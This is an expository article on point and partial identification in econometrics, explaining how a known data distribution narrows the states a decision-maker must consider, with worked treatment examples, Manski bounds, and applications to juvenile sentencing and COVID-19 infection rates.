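# Point and Partial Identification in Decision-Making: What Knowing the Distribution of the Data Settles

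## The planner's problem and what data can tell

In statistics and econometrics (statistical methods for economics), identification is the study of what unlimited data of a given kind could reveal. A quantity is point-identified when such data would fix its value, and partially identified when they would rule out some values but leave more than one possible. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026), researchers for most of the twentieth century treated identification as all or nothing and looked for assumptions strong enough to fix the quantity they wanted to know. Systematic work on partial identification began in the 1990s, much of it by Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, but the name became common only in the early 2000s.

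Anyone who must act on evidence can calculate the best action if only one account of the world fits the data. If several accounts fit and the best action differs among them, more calculation on the same data will not show which action is best, and the decision-maker has to choose on some other reasonable ground.

### Actions, states and welfare

Economists often call the decision-maker in such problems the planner. The usual example is a health authority choosing a treatment for a population, but the planner need not be a public body. The planner chooses from a set C of possible actions. The result of an action also depends on facts the planner does not know, and a complete description of those facts is called a state of nature, or state. The state space S is the set of all states the planner considers possible before seeing any data. A welfare function w assigns a number w(c, s) to each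 action c in each state s, with higher numbers for better results.

In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) takes the set of actions as given by the situation, while the planner supplies the welfare function and the state space. The welfare function expresses what the planner wants, and specifying it can require hard judgements. For example, to compare aggressive treatment of a patient with surveillance, a planner has to put the harm of the illness and the harm of the side effects on one scale. The state space contains the states of the world that the planner believes are possible. It should rest on plausible theory and the available evidence, but it offers no protection against possibilities the planner did not think of.

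One state on the list, s*, is the true one. If the planner knew which, they would choose the action that maximises w(·, s*), without needing probabilities or any attitude to uncertainty. Now suppose there are two possible states, and action A yields more in one while action B yields more in the other. A planner who cannot tell which state is true cannot carry out this maximisation, and can at most look for what Manski calls a "reasonable" way to choose.

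### Two treatments for one population

In an invented study, 60% of the people received treatment A, and half of them succeeded. The other 40% received treatment B, and 70% of them succeeded. A planner must choose one of the two treatments for everyone in a similar population. Each person's outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so welfare, the average outcome, is the success rate. The only features of a state s that matter to the planner are w(A, s), the share of the population that would succeed if everyone received A, and w(B, s), the share that would succeed if everyone received B.

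The set-up assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which would be false of a vaccine against a contagious disease. It also leaves cost and side effects out of welfare. Finally, "like" has to mean that the success rates in the study population would also hold in the new one. Otherwise the planner must also infer the new population's rates from those in the study.

Of the whole study population, 30% received A and succeeded, 30% received A and failed, 28% received B and succeeded, and 12% received B and failed. The success rate was 70% for B and 50% for A, but these rates describe different people, so they don't by themselves show that B is better. If doctors mostly gave B to the milder cases, B's higher rate may be due more to the patients than to the treatment. To compute w(B, s), the planner would need to know how the 60% who received A would have fared on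 B, and to compute w(A, s), how the 40% who received B would have fared on A. Nobody could have observed these outcomes, which economists call counterfactual, because each person received only one treatment.

The same limit applies outside medicine. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald described a field trial of several crop varieties on a square of plots, with one variety planted on each plot. With three varieties there are nine plots and 27 possible yields, one for each variety on each plot. The experimenter observes nine of them.

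### Dominance, regret and the three criteria

A planner can sometimes rule out an action without knowing the state. An action is dominated (strictly speaking, weakly dominated) if some other action does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. Decision theorists almost all agree that a planner should not choose a dominated action, because switching to the action that dominates it never does worse and may do better. In the example, neither treatment dominates before the planner has looked at any data, because the possible states include one in which A would succeed for everyone and B for no one, and another in which the reverse is true.

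To measure how bad a wrong choice would be, one compares an action with the best available in the same state. The regret of action c in state s is

max over d ∈ C of w(d, s) − w(c, s),

that is, the welfare lost by taking c when s is true. The best action for a state has zero regret there. The table shows two states that a planner in the example might entertain. They are far from the whole list.

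| State | w(A, s) | w(B, s) | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| s₂ | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

When neither action dominates, the planner needs a criterion that reduces the welfare function, which has two arguments, to a score for each action. Three such criteria have been prominent.

The oldest, with roots in the eighteenth century, is subjective expected welfare. The planner places a probability π(s) on each state and solves

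max over c ∈ C of Σ π(s) · w(c, s),

where the sum runs over all s ∈ S and becomes an integral when the states form a continuum. The motive is that a planner with credible probabilities should let each state count in proportion to them. With a probability of one half on each state in the table, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.60.

Maximin needs no probabilities. It is the solution of

max over c ∈ C of [ min over s ∈ S of w(c, s) ],

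and its motive is to secure the highest guaranteed level of welfare. In the table, A guarantees 0.40 and B guarantees 0.50.

Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 according to *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), also does without probabilities. It is the solution of

min over c ∈ C of { max over s ∈ S of [ max over d ∈ C of w(d, s) − w(c, s) ] }.

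The aim here is to stay as close as possible to the best action, whichever state is true. In the table, the largest regret is 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B.

With these numbers, B is the best choice under all three criteria. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) shows that if S held only one state, all three would reduce to maximising w in that state. This is why it matters so much how many states the data can rule out.

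### Two ways in which data fall short

Data can leave a planner uncertain for two different reasons. One is that there are too few observations. Suppose the study had covered only 100 people, 60 of them on A. The success rate among those 60 would have a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of about six and a half percentage points, so if the true rate were 50%, the study could easily find 44% or 57%. With 10,000 people, 6,000 of them on A, the standard error falls to about two thirds of a point. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty imprecision, and more observations of the same kind can reduce it to any level the planner is willing to fund.

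The other shortfall does not shrink as the study grows, because the researcher sees each participant's outcome under only one of the two treatments. Unless the planner knows something about why some people received A and others B, a larger study gives no better idea of how often B would have succeeded among the people who received A. This is an identification problem. In Manski's account, two things can reduce it, stronger assumptions or a new sampling process that yields a different kind of data.

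A researcher with a single finite sample faces both shortfalls at once and may find it hard to say how much of the uncertainty comes from each. The economist Tjalling Koopmans found a way to separate them.

### Koopmans's separation

Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution that generated them, and the second from that distribution to the economic relationships behind it. Small samples are a problem only for the first step. To study the second step by itself, Koopmans assumed that the distribution of the observations was fully known, so any remaining uncertainty could not be due to sample size. He acknowledged that no finite number of observations gives such knowledge, calling it "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation."

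Koopmans's first example was a market in which price and quantity settle where supply and demand meet, while both schedules shift at random each period. Suppose a price rise of one unit cuts the quantity demanded by 1 and raises the quantity supplied by 1. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation, and presents the result as demand. On this false schedule, a unit rise in price cuts demand by only 1/3. The prankster then adds two fifths of the demand equation to three fifths of the supply equation and presents the result as supply, which rises by only 1/5 when price rises by one unit. Every price and quantity the market produces satisfies the false equations as exactly as the true ones, and the false schedules slope in the right directions, so no number of observations can show which pair is true.

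If a government taxed each item sold by one unit, the true schedules imply that sales would fall by 1/2, while the prankster's false ones imply a fall of 1/8. A planner deciding whether the revenue is worth the lost trade needs to know which figure is right, but could not learn this from any amount of data on the untaxed market.

Koopmans also showed that if the good is a crop whose supply depends on rainfall, and rainfall has no direct effect on demand, then adding rainfall records determines the demand schedule but not the supply schedule. If the researcher can also justify assuming that the random shifts in supply and demand are independent, the supply schedule is determined as well. The first remedy adds a variable and the second adds an assumption, rather than more observations of price and quantity. Both depend on the model being right, and the first fails if rainfall does not affect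 supply.

Koopmans argued that the distribution of the data is enough for some purposes, such as forecasting when nothing changes between the period of observation and the period of the forecast. In the treatment example, if doctors went on assigning A and B as they did in the study, a planner could predict a success rate of 58%, the sum of the 30% and the 28%, without a theory of why patients succeed. But the planner must choose between treating everyone with A and treating everyone with B, and neither arrangement was observed in the study. A decision that changes how things work requires knowing what would happen under the change, and the distribution from before the change may or may not provide that information.

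A year later, in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) stated the consequence in general form, that anything the distribution of the observed variables does not imply is beyond statistical inference. They placed the question of identification logically before estimation and hypothesis testing. They also warned that researchers will be tempted to choose assumptions because they make a quantity identifiable. They held that scientific honesty forbids this, and that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject.

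For the planner, Koopmans's supposition means knowing the sampling distribution Q, the probability distribution that generates the data. In the treatment example, Q consists of the four shares, 30%, 30%, 28% and 12%, treated as exact population values rather than sample estimates.

### Wald's theory and its later union with identification

Wald was meanwhile building a general theory of decisions from samples. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, finds its main concepts already present in a 1939 paper; his book followed in 1950. The experimenter knows only that the true distribution F belongs to some class of distributions, and a function W(F, d) gives the loss from decision d when F is true. Before seeing any data, the experimenter adopts a rule that assigns a decision to every possible sample. Wald judged a rule by its risk, the expected loss plus the expected cost of making the observations.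 One rule is uniformly better than another, or dominates it, if its risk is no higher under any F and lower under at least one.

This theory does not include identification. Wald wrote that decision problems arise only when the distribution is not completely known, which excludes Koopmans's starting point of a known distribution. Yet Wald knew identification well, and contributed a paper on the identification of systems of equations to a volume published in 1950 by the Cowles Commission, Koopmans's research institute. Econometricians took up identification and estimation but not decision theory, which, as Manski notes, none of the papers in that volume mentions. From 2000 onwards, Manski combined identification with decision theory. In his version, each state in S implies a sampling distribution, and a planner who knows Q rules out every state that implies a different one. The remaining states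 form the identified set, and the planner applies the criteria to them.

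## Listing the possible states and what each predicts

Knowing the sampling distribution Q helps a planner only if the planner has worked out what data each state would produce. The planner therefore first lists the states in S and, for each state s, calculates the distribution Q_s that would generate the data if s were true. The planner can do this before seeing any data.

### What a state has to specify

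A state must fix both the welfare of each action and the distribution of the data. In the treatment example, five numbers are enough. Let p be the share of the study population that received A. Let a₁ and b₁ be the success rates that these people would have on A and on B, and let a₂ and b₂ be the same two rates for the people who received B. Then

w(A, s) = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₂,

w(B, s) = p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₂.

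The distribution Q_s consists of the four shares the study would record: those that received A and succeeded, p·a₁; received A and failed, p·(1 − a₁); received B and succeeded, (1 − p)·b₂; and received B and failed, (1 − p)·(1 − b₂). The rates b₁ and a₂ affect welfare but do not appear in Q_s because they are counterfactual, so two states that differ only in b₁ or a₂ predict the same distribution of data.

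Q_s also depends on how the data reach the researcher. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) separates assumptions about how outcomes come about from assumptions about how researchers collect them, such as who drops out of a study. If a₁ = 0.50 but a fifth of the patients who failed never came back, a study that counted only returning patients would record a success rate on A of 56% instead of 50%. A planner who is unsure about dropout has to include the dropout rate in the state.

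Lewbel notes that in theory one could write down what each state implies for the data and compare every pair. But each of the five numbers can take any value from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many states, and in practice researchers use the kind of algebra that singled out b₁ and a₂. The logic is easier to see with a very short list of states.

### Four states and two distributions

Suppose the planner believes that only four states are possible. The first two are s₁ and s₂ from the earlier table of regrets. In all four, 60% of the study population received A.

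| State | a₁ | b₂ | b₁ | a₂ | Implied distribution | w(A, s) | w(B, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.75 | Q | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| s₂ | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.25 | Q | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| s₃ | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Q | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| s₄ | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Q′ | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Here Q is the distribution from the study, and the four shares in Q′ are 42%, 18%, 20% and 20%. (The 0.37 is rounded from 11/30.)

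The first three states are different explanations of the same data. In s₁, the doctors gave B to the people who would have done better on either treatment, and A is the better treatment for both groups. In s₃, the two groups would have responded alike, so the raw success rates, 50% for A and 70% for B, are also the rates the planner would get by giving everyone A or everyone B.

The identified set, the states that Q does not rule out, is

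S(Q) = { s ∈ S : Q_s = Q }.

If the distribution is Q, the identified set is {s₁, s₂, s₃}, and if it is Q′, the identified set is {s₄}. States that imply the same distribution are observationally equivalent, and this relation divides the list into classes. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models (2026)* makes the general point that data can distinguish between distributions, and therefore between classes, but no amount of such data can separate two states in the same class. The identified set S(Q) is the class that contains the true state.

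The true state is point-identified when S(Q) contains only that state. It is partially identified when Q rules out some of the listed states but leaves more than one, as Q does here by ruling out s₄. If every listed state implied Q, the true state would be unidentified, as it would be here if the list contained only s₁, s₂ and s₃.

### Identification in one state and in all of them

The states s₁ and s₄ have the same welfare, since in both A would succeed for 60% of people and B for 50%. In s₄ a planner would learn from the data that A is better, but in s₁ the planner could not rule out s₂ or s₃, in which B is better. So the same decision problem can be easy in one state and hard in another, even when each treatment has the same success rate in both.

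A planner who already knows Q need only look at S(Q). A planner still deciding whether to run the study doesn't know which distribution it will reveal, so Manski defines a stronger property for this case. The state is uniformly point-identified if no two states on the list imply the same distribution. The four-state list lacks this property, although the state is point-identified when the truth is s₄.

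Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, make the same distinction between identifiability at one distribution and identifiability everywhere. Their example of a map that is not one-to-one is squaring, since 2 and −2 both have the square 4. Suppose a study could reveal only the square of w(B, s) − w(A, s). If the square were 0, the planner would know that the treatments were equally good. If it were 0.04, the difference could be 0.2 or −0.2, and the planner would know the size of the difference but not which treatment to choose.

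Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a state as locally identified if no other state in some neighbourhood of it is observationally equivalent to it. In the squaring case, a difference of 0.2 meets this weaker condition because no nearby number has the same square. This is of little use to the planner, since it does not rule out −0.2, which has the same square and reverses the choice.

### Supply and demand

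Lewbel dates economists' recognition of the identification problem to 1915, when Philip Wright pointed out that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand.

In Koopmans's version of the market, a state consists of the two schedules and the distribution of the random shifts that move them. Q is the joint distribution of price and quantity. Koopmans gave a geometrical argument, in addition to the prankster's algebra, for why many states imply the same Q. Each period's price and quantity can be plotted as a point. For any downward slope for demand and any upward slope for supply, we can draw a line of each slope through every point. The heights of these lines differ between periods, and the differences are the shifts that the chosen slopes require.

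Suppose the price rises by 1 and the quantity by 2 from one period to the next. If demand falls by 1 for each unit of price and supply rises by 1, then demand must have shifted up by 3 and supply by 1. With the prankster's slopes, −1/3 for demand and 1/5 for supply, demand must have shifted up by 7/3 and supply by 9/5. Since nobody observes the shifts, we can calculate shifts that fit the data in this way for every period and every pair of slopes with the right signs.

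S(Q) therefore contains a state for each such pair. The state is technically partially identified, because Q determines the distribution of the shifts once the slopes are given. But the slopes, which a planner considering a tax would want to know, are unidentified apart from their signs, and the signs came from the model.

Wright's later work already contained a solution. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables (2025)* recounts that an appendix to his 1928 book used weather conditions to estimate how demand responds to price, then examined the welfare effects of tariffs and taxes. Koopmans's rainfall example works in the same way, and he extended it by adding consumers' income, which affects demand but not supply. The data then determine both schedules in almost every state that the model allows. The exceptions are states in which rainfall has no effect on supply,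 which leaves the demand schedule undetermined, and states in which income has no effect on demand, which leaves the supply schedule undetermined.

Identification in this market therefore holds in almost every possible state, but not in all of them. Lewbel calls a quantity generically identified when the values at which identification fails are a negligible part of those possible. A planner who knows the distribution can tell whether the true state is one of the exceptions, because if rainfall had no effect on supply, neither price nor quantity would vary with it. If rainfall had a very small effect, the demand schedule would be point-identified, but ordinary samples might provide little information about it. Economists call this sampling problem weak identification.

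### Identifying one feature of the state

A planner rarely needs to know the whole state. A feature of the state is any quantity g(s) that one can calculate from it, and it is point-identified if it has the same value in every state in S(Q). Dufour and Hsiao use this definition, as does *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis (2021)*. In the four-state list with Q known, a₁ and b₂ are point-identified even though the state is not. The welfare of A and the welfare of B are not point-identified, because A's could be 0.60, 0.40 or 0.50 and B's could be 0.50 or 0.70.

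In another of Koopmans's examples, demand depends on price, this year's income and last year's income, while supply depends on price alone. Suppose a unit of this year's income raises the quantity demanded by 0.4 and a unit of last year's raises it by 0.2. The prankster can again add two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and call the result demand. This changes the price slope and shrinks the two income effects to about 0.27 and 0.13. But income enters only the demand equation, so the mixing multiplies both effects by two thirds, and last year's income still counts half as much as this year's. The data determine this ratio but not the response to price.

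States with different distributions can share the same value of a feature, so a feature's value, unlike a state, need not imply a single Q. In the table, w(B, s) = 0.50 holds in s₁, which implies Q, and in s₄, which implies Q′. Whether the values 0.50 and 0.70 can be told apart depends on the distribution, because both are possible under Q but only 0.50 is possible under Q′. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) uses two terms from the economists Andrew Chesher and Adam Rosen to make this distinction. Values are potentially observationally equivalent if both are possible under some distribution, and observationally equivalent if both are possible under the actual one. A planner who knows the actual distribution only has to consider whether values are observationally equivalent.

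### States missing from the list

S(Q) is a subset of S, so data can remove states from the list but never add one. The true state is in S(Q) if and only if the planner included it in S.

The planner can sometimes tell from the data that the list omits a state. If the planner had listed only s₄ and the study produced Q, no listed state would be consistent with Q, and the planner would know the list was wrong. Molinari, following Manski, calls an assumption refutable if data could leave the identified set empty in this way.

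Other omissions cannot be detected from the data. Suppose the planner rules out s₁ and s₂ because the raw success rates are easiest to interpret if both groups would have responded alike, as in s₃. When the study produces Q, the identified set is {s₃}, so the planner concludes that the truth is point-identified and that B is better by 20 percentage points. But if s₁ is true, A is better by 10 points. A larger study would not expose the mistake, because s₁ and s₃ imply the same distribution. Molinari's example of such a non-refutable assumption is that unobserved outcomes follow the same pattern as observed ones. This assumption reduces the identified set to a single value and can never make it empty.

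An assumption that data could refute can still mislead when the data happen to fit it. Molinari reports a warning from the economists Maria Ponomareva and Elie Tamer that a wrong model can make the identified set "spuriously tight". Suppose that a survey records earnings only in brackets, which show that average earnings lie between 20,000 and 40,000 at age 25, between 40,000 and 60,000 at age 45, and between 20,000 and 40,000 at age 65. For simplicity, the researcher lists only states in which average earnings follow a straight line with age. On a straight line, the value at 45 is the mean of the values at 25 and 65, which can't exceed 40,000, so the only line that fits is flat at 40,000. The researcher now has an exact answer at each age, although the data alone leave a range of 20,000. If the true averages are 30,000, 50,000 and 30,000, the answer is wrong at all three ages. If the lower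 bound at age 45 had been 41,000, no line would have fitted and the researcher would have discovered the error.

People who use models routinely shorten the list, often knowingly. Manski describes a model as replacing the state space with a model space, which may be part of the state space or may not overlap with it at all. He does not reject models, but says the planner should judge the action a model recommends by its welfare in every state believed possible, including those the model leaves out. In the example, cutting the list to s₃ and s₄ leads the planner to choose B when the study produces Q. Over the three states that survive, the largest regrets are the same as in the earlier table, and B's is smaller. The short list therefore did limited harm, though the planner needs the longer list to find that out.

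A common precaution in research on robust decisions is to start from a model, add the states close to it, and then act as if the enlarged model were correct. Manski observes that these additions often relax strong assumptions only modestly. Letting b₁ and a₂ in s₃ vary by five percentage points either way would add many states to the list but still leave out s₁, where b₁ is 0.37 and a₂ is 0.75.

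## Working out which states survive when the distribution is known

When there are infinitely many states, the planner cannot check each one against Q. Instead, the planner usually writes the quantity of interest as a sum, fills in the parts that Q determines, and lets every other part take each value it could have.

### Missing outcomes

The method is easiest to follow when the only difficulty is missing outcomes. In the earlier example of patients who drop out, everyone in the group received A, half of them succeeded, and a fifth of those who failed never came back. The researchers therefore have results for 90% of the group, and 50 of every 90 results are successes. They do not know how the other 10% fared.

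By the law of total probability, the success rate of the whole group is the average of the rates in its two parts, weighted by their sizes:

P(y = 1) = P(y = 1 | seen) · P(seen) + P(y = 1 | missing) · P(missing).

The data determine every factor on the right except P(y = 1 | missing). The first product is 50/90 × 0.90 = 0.50, and the missing share is 0.10. The success rate of the group is therefore 0.50 if all the missing patients failed and 0.60 if they all succeeded. The identified set for the rate is the interval [0.50, 0.60], and its width equals the missing share.

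Manski gives the same bound for outcomes on any scale. For any number d, the share of people whose outcome is d or less satisfies

P(y ≤ d | seen) · P(seen) ≤ P(y ≤ d) ≤ P(y ≤ d | seen) · P(seen) + P(missing).

Researchers often get a single estimate instead of an interval by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that the patients who left did as well on average as those who stayed. In the earlier example, this assumption gives 56%, but the true rate is 50%, the lowest value in the interval. A planner who dismissed the ends of the interval as far-fetched would therefore have ruled out the true rate. Manski accepts the assumption for an ideal randomised experiment, in which all participants take the treatment they are given and stay to the end, but thinks it is rarely credible elsewhere.

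### The outcomes of the other treatment

In 1990 Manski applied this reasoning to treatments. The missing outcomes are now the counterfactual ones, so for treatment t the missing share is the share of people who received something else:

E[y(t)] = E[y(t) | received t] · P(received t) + E[y(t) | received another] · P(received another).

Here E stands for an average. In the running example, the unseen averages are a₂ for treatment A and b₁ for treatment B, and the two equations become

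w(A, s) = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 · a₂ = 0.30 + 0.40 · a₂,

w(B, s) = 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 · b₁ = 0.28 + 0.60 · b₁.

As a₂ and b₁ range from 0 to 1, w(A, s) ranges from 0.30 to 0.70 and w(B, s) from 0.28 to 0.88. The interval for A is narrower because more people received A. With two treatments, the widths always add up to 1, since everyone who didn't receive one treatment received the other. In Wald's field trial, each of the three crop varieties grows on a third of the plots, so each variety's interval would cover two thirds of the range of possible yields.

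### Why the bounds are sharp

A bound can be correct without being as narrow as the data allow. The interval from 0.20 to 0.90 also contains every possible value of w(A, s), but it includes values that no surviving state has. To show that a bound is sharp, one must find, for each value inside it, a state that has that value and implies Q.

The treatment example allows a stronger result, which covers both treatments at once. Take any pair of success rates (α, β), with α between 0.30 and 0.70 and β between 0.28 and 0.88. Let

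a₂ = (α − 0.30) / 0.40 and b₁ = (β − 0.28) / 0.60.

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so they are possible success rates. Together with p = 0.60, a₁ = 0.50 and b₂ = 0.70, they make up a state that implies Q, and in that state A succeeds for a share α of the population and B for a share β. For example, (α, β) = (0.60, 0.50) gives a₂ = 0.75 and b₁ = 11/30, which is state s₁ from the earlier list.

If we plot w(A, s) on one axis and w(B, s) on the other, the surviving states fill a rectangle. At its corners, each unseen rate is 0 or 1.

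| a₂ | b₁ | w(A, s) | w(B, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Few planners would find the third row plausible, because in that state everyone who received B would have succeeded on A, and everyone who received A would have failed on B. But Q is compatible with it, so only an assumption could rule it out. The better treatment also differs between the second and third rows.

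The rectangle is sharp for a planner whose state space contains every combination of the five numbers. If the planner had good reason to list only the four states of the earlier table, S(Q) would consist of three points inside the rectangle.

Sharp intervals for two quantities do not always combine into a sharp rectangle. Suppose a clinic rates its patients' recovery as 1, 2 or 3. It has ratings of 1 for 30% of them, 2 for 20% and 3 for 30%, and the remaining 20% are missing. The sharp interval for the share rated 1 is 0.30 to 0.50, and the sharp interval for the share rated 2 or less is 0.50 to 0.70. Yet the two shares cannot both be 0.50, because then no patient would have a rating of 2, and at least 20% do. The second share must exceed the first by at least 0.20, which removes half the rectangle and leaves a triangle.

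Molinari (2019), in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, an earlier version of the survey, uses the term "outer region" for a set that contains every possible value and may also contain impossible ones. Outer regions are often much easier to work out, and they can be enough for some purposes, such as showing that a policy does no harm. But a planner who uses one loses some of the information in the data and is less likely to notice if the assumptions are wrong.

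### Outcomes without limits

All these bounds rely on outcomes having a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose a planner wants to know the average cost of treating a patient, and records are missing for 1% of patients. The other 99% cost 1,000 dollars on average, so they contribute 990 dollars to the overall average. If the missing patients also cost 1,000 dollars on average, the overall average is 1,000 dollars. If they cost a million on average, it is 10,990. Without a ceiling on the cost of a patient, the overall average has no upper bound, however small the missing share. Its lower bound is 990 dollars, because costs cannot be negative. If an outcome had no limit in either direction, its average would have neither an upper nor a lower bound.

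If outcomes must lie between K₀ and K₁, the interval for the average has width (K₁ − K₀) · P(missing). With a ceiling of 50,000 dollars per patient, the average cost lies between 990 and 1,490 dollars. Raising the ceiling to 100,000 dollars doubles the width, so the planner needs a good reason for the ceiling.

Averages are unusual in this respect. The share of patients who cost at most a given amount always lies between 0 and 1, so Manski's bound on P(y ≤ d) holds even when costs have no ceiling. Because only 1% of patients are missing, the median cost, the amount that half the patients exceed, lies between about the 49.5th and the 50.5th percentile of the recorded costs, wherever the missing patients fall in the ranking.

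A planner who has to pay the total bill still needs the average. Manski criticises economists' habit of replacing the quantity that matters for a decision with one they can point-identify.

### Harder cases

Finding the rectangle took little algebra because a₂ and b₁ can vary separately. When the assumptions link unknown quantities, finding the bounds usually requires a computer.

In the 1990s the computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl did this for trials in which researchers assign treatments at random but some patients take the other treatment. A patient may succeed on both treatments, on A only, on B only or on neither. A patient may also follow the assignment, always take A, always take B, or do the opposite of what the researchers ask. The four possible responses to the treatments and four to the assignment make sixteen types of patient, and a state lists the share of patients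 of each type. Because the assignment is random, these shares are the same among patients assigned to A and patients assigned to B.

Each frequency observed in the trial, such as the share of patients assigned to A who took B and succeeded, is a sum of some of the sixteen shares. The success rate if everyone took A is also such a sum, as is the success rate if everyone took B. The researcher looks for the largest and smallest difference between these two rates among the lists of shares that match all the frequencies. Because all these quantities are sums of shares, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The resulting bound is sharp because any weighted average of two lists that fit the data also fits, so every difference between the smallest and the largest is possible too.

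Economic models often lead to inequalities. Suppose two supermarket chains are each deciding whether to open a store in towns that can support only one. A model may imply that exactly one chain enters such a town without implying which. The share of towns where the first chain is alone must then be at least the share where only that chain could make a profit, and at most that share plus the share where either chain could profit alone. Economists call these restrictions moment inequalities because they limit averages, or moments, of the observed data. The identified set for the model's parameters (here, the numbers that determine profits) contains every value that satisfies all the inequalities.

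One way to find this set is to define a function that is zero when a candidate value satisfies all the inequalities and positive otherwise, then search for its zeros. Molinari describes computing such sets as difficult when there are more than a few parameters. With 100 trial values for each of five parameters, for example, there are ten billion combinations to check. By contrast, most sharp sets for missing or incomplete data are easy to compute.

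### Sentencing young offenders in Utah

Judges in juvenile courts can send an offender to a residential facility or give a nonresidential sentence. Manski and Nagin (1998), in *Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects*, used records from Utah to study how this choice affects reoffending. Tabarrok's (2008) lecture notes, *Manski Bounds*, go through their numbers. The data covered 13,197 juveniles, 11% of whom received residential treatment. Within two years, 77% of the juveniles in residential treatment had reoffended, against 59% of the others. The treatment may not have caused this difference of 18 percentage points, because judges may have sent the juveniles who were most likely to reoffend to residential facilities.

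The calculation is the same as for A and B, except that a lower rate is now better. If every juvenile received residential treatment, the reoffending rate would be at least 0.11 × 0.77, or about 0.08, and at most 0.97. If none did, it would be between 0.53 and 0.64. Because 89% of the juveniles went without residential treatment, the records narrow down the reoffending rate without it fairly well, but they contain almost no information about the rate if everyone received it.

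The effect of residential treatment on reoffending is the difference between the two rates. Tabarrok gives its interval as −0.56 to 0.44, so residential treatment could lower the reoffending rate by up to 56 percentage points or raise it by up to 44. The interval is one unit wide, as it must be with two treatments when nothing limits the unseen rates. Without any data, it would run from −1 to 1.

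Manski and Nagin also tried two models of how judges decide. In the first, judges choose the sentence that makes reoffending least likely. In the second, called skimming, judges give residential treatment to the offenders they consider high-risk and other sentences to the rest. The table gives the interval for the effect in each case, by the juvenile's number of previous court referrals.

| Earlier referrals | Juveniles | Raw difference | No assumptions | Judges minimise reoffending | Skimming |
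|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,406 | 0.09 | −0.48 to 0.52 | −0.02 to 0.50 | −0.48 to 0.09 |
| One | 2,719 | 0.07 | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.03 to 0.26 | −0.65 to 0.07 |
| Two or more | 3,072 | 0.02 | −0.65 to 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.13 | −0.65 to 0.02 |

The raw difference within each row is much smaller than the overall difference of 18 points. So part of the 18 points arose because juveniles with more referrals reoffended more often and were more likely to receive residential treatment. Sorting the juveniles this way does not narrow the no-assumptions interval, which is still one unit wide in every row.

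If judges minimise reoffending, residential treatment can reduce it by only a few percentage points, because judges would already have given it to everyone it helps, and few juveniles received it. Under skimming, judges send the riskier juveniles to residential treatment, so the treatment can increase reoffending by at most the raw difference in reoffending rates between juveniles who received it and those who didn't.

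Manski and Nagin then also assumed that juveniles in different court districts respond alike to a sentence, although judges in those districts follow different sentencing rules. For juveniles with two or more referrals, the interval became 0.02 to 0.06 if judges minimise reoffending, which means that residential treatment increases reoffending, and −0.62 to −0.11 under skimming, which means that treatment reduces it. Tabarrok concludes that the results depend much more on what one assumes about judges than on the data.

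### Infections in the first weeks of COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, governments needed to know how many people had caught the new coronavirus, but few people had been tested. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, treated this as a problem of missing outcomes, using data from Illinois, New York and Italy. They reported no standard errors because the data were complete counts of the tests in each place, not a sample. Koopmans's supposition that the distribution is known is unusually close to true in this case.

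The population consists of people who tested positive, people who tested negative and people who were not tested. Manski and Molinari assumed that everyone who tested positive was infected, and that between 10% and 40% of those who tested negative were infected. In Illinois, about 0.5% of the population had been tested by 6 April, and 19.5% of the tests were positive. With no further assumption, the infection rate among the other 99.5% could be anything from 0 to 1, so the interval for Illinois's infection rate would be at least 0.995 wide.

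To narrow the interval, they assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This was reasonable because the authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near someone infected. In Illinois, the infection rate among tested people could be at most 0.195 + 0.40 × 0.805 = 0.517. Under the assumption, this was also the upper limit for untested people, and therefore for the whole state. The lower limit was 0.001, the rate if no untested person was infected. The corresponding intervals were 0.008 to 0.645 for New York and 0.003 to 0.510 for Italy.

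Manski and Molinari also used the fact that the share of people who have ever been infected cannot fall over time. Italy's upper limit on 6 April was 0.510, so the limit for each earlier date could be no higher, even where the test data up to that date gave a limit of 0.52.

The upper limits depend heavily on the assumption that up to 40% of negative results were wrong. If at most 10% had been wrong, the upper limit for Illinois would have been 0.28. Manski and Molinari found no firm evidence for a precise figure, only press reports of doctors' opinions and a study of rapid influenza tests in which about 85% of negative results were correct. In this case, better knowledge of the tests' accuracy would have narrowed the interval more than moderately more testing.

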